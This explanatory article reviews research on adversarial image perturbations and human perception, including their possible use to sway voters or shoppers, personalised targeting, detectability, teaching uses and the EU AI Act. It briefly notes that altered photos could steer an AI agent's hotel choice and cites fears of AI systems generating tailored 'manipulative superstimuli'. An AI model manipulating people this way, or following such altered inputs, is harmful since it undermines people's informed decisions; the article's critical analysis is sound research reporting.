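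So changes of only 3% per value can sometimes make a picture look like something else. But that limit is three times the one in the conjecture, and an outline is much easier to alter when the whole animal is a few dozen pixels across. The attack also accepted any wrong class instead of aiming for a chosen one, and the only human raters were three of the researchers. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks of the same size on another model often changed what people saw too, but this was only an informal observation.

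### How closely robust models match the brain and human judgment

Recordings from monkeys suggest that nearly invisible changes to an image can have strong effects inside the visual system. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) studied three macaques with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust model to those responses and used it to alter new photographs so that chosen sites would become more active while the others stayed the same. They tested the altered photographs the next day.

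At one recording site, ordinary pictures produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes per second, while the altered ones produced 514 on average. Across the main experiments, activity moved in the intended direction by about 2.7 times its normal standard deviation, roughly two and a half times as much as the unintended changes. The model predicted even larger effects, so it is not an exact copy of the monkeys' visual system.

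The researchers could barely see the changes to the pictures, but they did not test what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different patterns of activity in this region may correspond to nearly the same perception. If so, a perturbation could change the activity greatly without making the picture look different, and we cannot infer from the recordings how easily people would mistake one object for another.

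There is also evidence that robust models and people often classify images differently. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues reported a test of four robust models on 1,008 images designed to make them disagree. For each image, they took two models and used an image generator to search for a picture that one would confidently call a lion, for example, and the other a race car. These were therefore not photographs with small perturbations. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

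The four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The design forces the average to be 50%, however closely the models resemble people, because the two models in a pair always give opposite answers and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. One model could still have stood out, since in a simulation, a model with the average person's preferences scored about 85 to 88% even on images built to make it disagree with the others. But none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others, even on images where people said they were certain.

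A comparison with 17 other robust models avoids this problem because the team didn't use them to make the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so disagreement among people can't explain the whole gap. The gap might be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images were unusual and the team chose them to make robust models disagree.

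Models that were harder to fool did not agree with people noticeably more often, so more adversarial training may not produce perturbations that affect people more strongly. In the nine-animal experiment, Gaziv and colleagues had already found that training at a budget of 10 gave somewhat weaker effects on people than training at a budget of 3.

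## Could altered images be used to manipulate people?

No published experiment appears to show that subtle perturbations can change whom people trust, how they vote or what they buy. But when Elsayed and colleagues reported the effect in 2018, they warned that someone might affect an election by altering a politician's photo to make the politician look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Veerabadran and colleagues argued in 2023 that the effect, though weak on any one person, can still be reliable across a population. A program can make the images automatically in huge numbers and aim each one at a chosen result. Viewers who notice the changes may mistake them for noise. The team compares this with priming, in which something people have seen influences a later judgment without their realising it. The comparison adds little support, because other psychologists could not replicate several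 well-known priming results. The team says that it did not test any practical use, and that nobody knows whether perturbations can target a quality such as trustworthiness.

Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, fears a broader kind of manipulation. In his talk, he said that he sometimes scrolls through Twitter for two hours, even though its algorithm only rearranges existing posts. He thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that used his history of online interactions to generate video, audio and text for his particular brain. It could make him addicted or outraged, or get him to buy any brand of soda. He sees adversarial images as a hint that such precise control is possible, and warns of "manipulative superstimuli". The hint is weak, because the experiments did not tailor any image to an individual.

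### What a two-point effect amounts to

At ε = 2, people chose the target version 52% of the time, or 520 of every 1,000 choices, where chance would give about 500. Someone who collected only 1,000 choices could not tell this from luck, because chance alone typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction (√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16). The Google team could detect the effect because its 389 participants made roughly 9,300 choices at ε = 2. "Reliable" therefore means that the average would probably exceed 50% again if the experiment were repeated, not that the effect is large enough to matter.

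Across ten million choices, a two-point shift would mean 200,000 extra choices for the target, but that shift was measured in a task where the visible content favoured neither answer. Participants judged which omelette looked more like a cat, and they had no stake in the result. Voters, by contrast, know the candidates' parties and policies, and shoppers know the price and have usually bought something similar before.

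The argument is strongest for people who are almost evenly undecided. Suppose 50,000 of a million voters are undecided and would otherwise split equally. If an altered photo swayed them as much as the cat question swayed the participants, 26,000 would choose the favoured candidate and 24,000 the opponent, a lead of 2,000 votes, which is enough to decide a very close election.

But this assumes that every undecided voter sees the photo, that nothing else they learn outweighs it and that the other side doesn't do the same. It also assumes that a perturbation can make a face look more trustworthy as easily as it makes an omelette look more cat-like, and that the extra trust turns into votes. Voters would also normally see only one version of the photo, whereas the participants compared two side by side. Seeing many altered photos might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to them.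 The 2023 experiments measured only immediate choices, so we can't tell from them which would happen.

### From resemblance to trust and choice

The obvious next experiment would replace the model that recognises cats with one that predicts how trustworthy a face looks. In *Trustworthiness judgments without the halo effect* (Oh, Wedel and colleagues, 2023), altering faces with such a model moved people's judgments of trustworthiness and attractiveness in the same direction. Anyone testing a perturbed photo of a politician would therefore have to check that the politician didn't simply look more attractive.

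No controlled study appears to have tested whether a subtle perturbation changes perceived trustworthiness, the viewer's emotions, memory or a real decision. Impressions of faces are easy to test, though. In *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023), 54 people compared pairs of edited portraits and said which face looked more trustworthy, dominant or attractive. Those edits changed the faces themselves rather than hiding a faint pattern in the photograph.

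More visible edits can have large effects. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used an image generator, guided by an AI judge, to edit pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates over several rounds while keeping the main object or person recognisable. When 154 people chose between versions, they picked the original in about 30% of its comparisons and the final version in 62 to 68%, depending on the editing method.

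The edits included warmer lighting and plants in hotels, and business clothes for job candidates. The team stresses that these edits are not adversarial perturbations. It also acknowledges that some of them added things worth having, which gave people some reason to prefer the edited images.

Edited pictures can also distort memory. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), people who saw AI-edited images reported an average of 3.8 false memories out of a possible 12, compared with 2.3 for people who saw unedited images. The average was 4.6 for people who saw videos made from the edited images.

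An advertiser or propagandist can also use a generated face instead of altering a real photograph. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites one study in which people rated generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones, and another in which people judged White AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of actual White people. These results don't concern faint perturbations, but they suggest that a manipulator has stronger tools available.

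Subtle perturbations influence models far more than people, so they may be more useful against software that chooses on someone's behalf. If a person lets an AI agent pick a hotel from photographs, altered photographs could change the agent's choice without the person ever seeing them.

### Images made for particular people

Two studies are relevant to Sohl-Dickstein's worry about personal targeting, though both used wholly generated images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that were ambiguous to models. In one method, they steered the generator so that one model would classify the image as a 3, for example, and another as a 7. They recruited 400 people to name the digits and kept the answers of the 246 who passed attention checks. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of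 the two intended digits.

The team then brought 18 people into the laboratory. Each named about 500 digits, and the team adjusted a separate model to fit each person's answers. It used these models to generate new digits for pairs of participants, aiming to make one person see a 3 and the other a 7.

The share of images on which the two people split between the intended digits rose by only about 3% compared with the first round, but among those splits, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12%. A model of the average person could do this only by luck, because it can't predict which of the two will see the 3. The result is therefore modest but real evidence that a model can learn how an individual sees, and that this can be used to steer the person's answers. However, the digits were designed to be ambiguous, and the participants had no reason to care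 which one they saw.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to facial expressions. They showed 1,678 generated faces for 200 milliseconds each, and participants chose which of six emotions each face showed. The team kept data from 66 of the 100 participants. For nearly 80% of the faces, more than 60% of the answers were one of the two emotions the team had targeted. Models fitted to individuals predicted their answers about 3% better than a model fitted to the whole group. Participants did not report their own feelings, and the team did not make faces tailored to particular people.

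### Would people notice, and would the pattern survive online?

People usually miss the smallest perturbations even when they are looking for them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people examples of perturbed photographs and then asked them to judge 50 pictures of birds, made up of ten photographs, each unaltered and with perturbations of size ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. People missed most of the smallest perturbations but spotted most of those of size 4 or more, including over 80% of those of size 8.

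The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the pattern and the picture. For example, people could not spot the protective noise on photographs of faces even at 4 levels. Someone scrolling through a news feed, with no warning, would presumably notice less than participants who had just learned what to look for.

A manipulator faces a trade-off, because larger perturbations bias people more but are easier to notice. Perturbations that people reliably miss shift their choices by only a percentage point or two. The much stronger perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with robust models changed each pixel value by about 20 levels on average. But those changes can look like part of the animal, so people might not recognise them as tampering. Noticing a pattern does not fully protect people either, since participants in the 2023 experiments still leaned towards the target at ε = 16,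 where many of the patterns are visible.

A manipulator also cannot use other models to predict what people will notice. *SCOOTER* (2025) found little relationship between how noticeable an image's alterations were to people and how many of four additional models the image fooled.

Websites often shrink and compress pictures, which could weaken a perturbation. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so if a pattern raises one value by 2 and lowers the next by 2, the average stays the same and that part of the pattern disappears. JPEG compression also discards fine detail. The 2023 team computed its perturbations to work at different sizes and angles, which probably helps. But no published study appears to have tested whether the effect on people survives a social network's processing.

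### Using altered images to teach

The same techniques can help people see what an image actually shows. Talbot and colleagues used them in a teaching method called L-WISE. They recruited 521 people for their experiments, which included lessons on four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion and two kinds of colon tissue.

Each lesson had 128 training pictures in eight blocks, and learners found out the right answer after every picture. The enhancement started at an L2 budget of 8 and halved with each block, then stopped after the sixth. The first block used only the 10% of pictures that the model judged easiest. This share rose by 15 percentage points per block until the seventh block included all pictures. Learners then took a test on 40 unaltered pictures, without feedback.

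The team also tried each half of the method separately for moths and skin lesions. Guessing would give 25% in both tests.

| Training pictures | Moth test accuracy | Moth training time | Skin test accuracy | Skin training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 14.0 min | 38% | 13.5 min |
| Enhanced only | 58% | 11.8 min | 45% | 13.1 min |
| Easier first only | 49% | 13.9 min | 44% | 11.5 min |
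| Both (L-WISE) | 60% | 11.1 min | 47% | 10.5 min |

The largest relative gain, 72% for skin lesions, was a rise from 13 to 22 percentage points above guessing. Enhancement alone produced most of the improvement in accuracy, and the full method was not significantly better.

Lessons that use altered pictures can change how people later judge unaltered ones. This effect lasts longer than one on a single choice between two pictures of omelettes, but researchers tested the learners right after the lesson and didn't check how long the benefit lasted. The learners were also trying to learn and received the correct answers, so the result is not evidence of covert persuasion.

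The work by Talbot's team shows how a lesson could mislead learners by accident. Strong enhancement tended to turn harmless moles into smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. The skin pictures also came mostly from people with pale skin, and the team warns that learners could pick up that bias.

### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Act's preamble mentions images that people cannot perceive, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines list pictures hidden inside other pictures as an example. A perturbation of size 2 could plausibly count as a subliminal technique.

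The ban applies only if the technique also has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be to that person, someone else or a group. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and take into account how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and whether small harms add up. The company does not have to intend the harm.

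Nudging someone towards a different brand of soda would hardly meet this standard, but pushing people into a ruinous investment might. Elections are less clear, because the Act lists systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which brings extra duties for their makers and users, but does not ban all of them. Since the ban also covers effects on groups, a regulator might not have to show that a picture changed any particular person's mind. The regulator would still need evidence that the pictures impaired people's decisions and were likely to cause serious harm. A two-point shift in people's choices of which omelette picture looks more like a cat is not evidence of either.
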